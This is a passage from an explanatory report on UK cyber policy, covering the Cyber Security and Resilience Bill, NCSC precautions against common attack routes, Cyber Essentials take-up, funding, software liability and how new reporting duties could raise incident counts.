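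Companies would have to notify regulators of an incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. The most serious breaches of the rules could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says Ofcom would regulate data centres, including most commercial ones with a capacity of at least one megawatt.

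The law would still not cover the supermarkets and carmakers that were the best-known victims of 2025. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists a minister's letter explaining why the food sector is not included, and carmaking is not among the regulated sectors either. The law could, though, apply to IT companies that serve these businesses.

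The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and it passed the House of Commons on 16 June 2026. In October the House of Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. MPs had rejected a similar register in June by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, so they may well reject this one too. Another major Lords vote was due on 24 November.

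### Which precautions stop which attacks?

The NCSC's basic advice has changed little, and the agency still considers basic security measures the best way to repel many common attacks. The table compares its main recommendations with the four routes that accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations.

| Precaution | Phishing | Misuse of valid accounts | Flaws in public-facing applications | Remote services |
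|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching | Only if the attack uses a known flaw | No | Yes, once a patch exists | Yes, if the attack uses a known flaw |
| Strong authentication | Often, because a stolen password is not enough | Usually | No | Usually, if the attacker has to log in |
| Cyber Essentials | Partly | Partly | Mostly, for known flaws | Mostly |
| Early Warning | May reveal an infection afterwards | May reveal suspicious activity | May reveal an exposed flaw | May reveal an exposed service |
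| Tested backups | No | No | No | No |

Strong authentication requires something beyond a password, such as a code from an app. The NCSC now prefers passkeys, which keep a secret on the user's device and work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect anything useful. Neither method helps much if an attacker persuades a help desk to reset someone's account.

Backups don't keep attackers out, but they let a victim recover without paying a ransom, provided at least one copy is out of the attacker's reach. An organisation should also practise restoring its systems, because an untested backup may be incomplete or take weeks to load.

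Cyber Essentials is a certificate for organisations that meet five basic requirements: firewalls, safe settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor tests the systems. The government often says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This figure probably overstates the scheme's effect, because companies that get certified are likely to be more careful in other ways too. A fair test would compare similar companies before and after certification.

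The scheme has long given organisations 14 days to fix serious flaws, which also looks slow for the threat officials now describe. If AI cuts the time attackers need to write an exploit from 10 days to one, as in the earlier invented example, a company that patches on the last permitted day is exposed for 13 days instead of four. Peter Haigh's advice in December to deal with vulnerabilities within hours was far stricter than the government's own certificate.

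Take-up is low but growing. DCMS reported that the scheme awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 15,185 were for the higher level. An organisation needs the basic certificate before it can get the higher one, so the number of certified organisations is probably nearer 46,000, or fewer than one for every 20 British businesses with employees. In November the government announced a £2.4 million fund to give small firms 75% off a new certificate.

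Organisations that use Early Warning register their internet addresses, and the NCSC alerts them when those addresses appear in reports of malicious activity or exposed flaws. The service matched and sent out more than 50 million events in a year, according to techUK's coverage of the 2026 review. An alert is useful only if somebody reads it and knows what to do, and many small firms would need to pay someone to do that.

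### Pledges or legal duties?

Chatham House argued in October 2025 that without regulation, incentives and enforcement, letters from ministers to company bosses would achieve little and many companies would keep treating security as a cost burden. Only about 4% of the companies that received the letter had signed the pledge by the launch, which supports this argument.

Jamie MacColl of RUSI also thought the number was low, but he told The Record that most of the largest companies probably met an equivalent standard already. Many hold certificates with far more controls than Cyber Essentials. If he is right, the lack of a signature is weak evidence that one of these companies is insecure. He also suggested that the pledge could be a step towards regulation, because a poor response would let ministers argue that they had tried a voluntary approach.

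In April, Jarvis defended the government by arguing that it can set standards, share intelligence and offer support, but cannot make companies' decisions for them. Legal duties also have drawbacks. A small supplier may spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on better backups, and rules written for one kind of attack can go out of date. These are good reasons to keep the rules simple and exempt the smallest firms, but weaker reasons to exempt a large company whose failure would hurt thousands of suppliers, as Jaguar Land Rover's did.

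The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wanted wider regulation and better-funded regulators. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the committee said the government "appears complacent" and the bill's scope was limited. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans did not match the severity of the threat. The government replied to the committee that it was already working across society to improve resilience. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding new sectors, but the government rejected the idea.

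Critics also point out that the state has not followed its own advice. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in January 2025 that 58 critical government IT systems had significant gaps in their defences. Departments also had at least 228 outdated systems and did not know how vulnerable these were. A year later, the government admitted that it would miss its 2030 target for making all its organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*. Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, told the Lords committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Yet the bill does not cover most of the public sector. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came less than two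 weeks after the committee published its report.

### Do warnings change what boards do?

Take-up of both Cyber Essentials and Early Warning grew in 2025–26. Ministers had asked large companies to use them, and these official warnings may have helped. But the year began just as Jaguar Land Rover's factories stopped, which probably worried more directors than ministers' speeches did. Marks & Spencer signed the pledge after an attack that cost it hundreds of millions of pounds. No published evidence separates the effect of official warnings from that of seeing a competitor shut down.

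Many boards had still not prepared. In a survey by the trade body Make UK, 30% of manufacturers said a cyber incident had affected them or their supply chain in the previous year. Only half of these had a response plan, according to a later Mondaq article also titled *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A plan is a basic precaution, and companies that had just dealt with an incident had good reason to write one.

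Exaggeration could make boards less likely to listen. In December the Cabinet Office said cyberattacks had affected a "record 43%" of companies in 2025, though the government's own survey had put the figure at 50% in 2023–24. A finance director who checks that claim, or learns that the doubling Jarvis described had reversed, has an excuse to ignore the next warning, even if it is right.

### Is the budget too small?

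The government estimates that cyberattacks cost British organisations £14.7 billion a year, and that a significant attack on a business costs almost £195,000 on average. Spread over three years, April's £90 million comes to £30 million a year, or about 0.2% of those annual losses. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone cost the economy about 21 times the full £90 million.

This comparison doesn't show how much the government should spend, though it makes the budget look tiny. The April money would pay for itself if it prevented just 0.2% of the losses, and it came on top of the £154 million in the Budget. Companies bear most of the damage, so they already have a reason to spend their own money. The loss estimate is uncertain. It comes from research that the government used to support its bill, but it leaves out wider disruption to the economy.

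The two loss figures imply about 75,000 significant attacks a year, hundreds of times the NCSC's highest count of nationally significant incidents, so much of the loss probably comes from attacks too small to involve the NCSC. That supports spending the £90 million on small firms, which rarely have security staff. Cyber Shield is for government and critical infrastructure, where attacks are rarer but can do far more harm.

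RUSI's Jarnecki pointed to a different limit in 2025, saying the NCSC was doing what it could within a "limited mandate". The NCSC can advise an organisation to replace an old server but cannot order it to. More money would pay for more advice and better alerts, but it would not give the NCSC the power to issue orders.

### Who should pay for insecure software?

Most of these measures put the work on the organisations that use software. Martin reports that in the October Budget, the government said it would consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", which could shift some of the cost to the companies that make the software.

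Customers usually can't inspect a product's code, and they pay for the damage when the product fails. A software maker that rushes a product out may gain sales and lose little if attackers later find a flaw. Making software makers liable for the damage would give them a reason to find flaws before release. Liability also fits the NCSC's view that manual patching cannot keep up with AI, and that technology should prevent whole classes of vulnerability.

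But every large program has flaws, and a maker cannot reasonably pay for all of them. Many products also include free code written by volunteers, who might stop sharing it if they could be sued. When an intruder uses a flaw that the maker has already patched, the maker could fairly blame the customer. A narrower rule could make makers liable only if they ignored accepted security practices or stopped issuing patches too soon, but it would not help a factory that cannot stop its machines to install a patch.

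### How the new duties could raise the count

The new reporting rules could raise the NCSC's figures even if the number of attacks stays the same. The existing regulations mainly require companies to report incidents that have already seriously disrupted a service. The bill would cover more kinds of organisation, as well as incidents that could cause serious harm but have not yet done so. Reports would go to the NCSC as well as to regulators. In October the government said it would look at how organisations could report near misses too, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government also proposed an amendment to gather more information about AI-related incidents.

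Suppose 100 serious attacks a year hit the companies the bill newly covers, and the NCSC now hears about 40 of them. If the law raises that to 90, the NCSC will learn of 50 more attacks even though the real number hasn't changed. Many could count as nationally significant, because Category 3 includes attacks that pose a considerable risk to essential services. If all 50 did, they would have raised the latest total from 80 to 130, an increase of 63%.

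The ransomware duty could greatly increase the number of reports. Britain has roughly 45,000 medium and large businesses. If 1% of them suffered a ransomware attack in a year, the same share as in the government's survey of all businesses, they would have to file about 450 reports. The NCSC received 317 reports of ransomware activity from all sources in the year to August 2024. Most of the new reports would probably concern attacks below the threshold for national significance, so total reports would rise more than the count of serious incidents.

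Regulators are expected to start enforcing the bill in 2028, the year by which the NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations. If the count jumps that year, some people will probably misread it as proof that AI is causing more attacks. The NCSC could prevent this by publishing a second total that leaves out incidents it learned of only because of the new duties.
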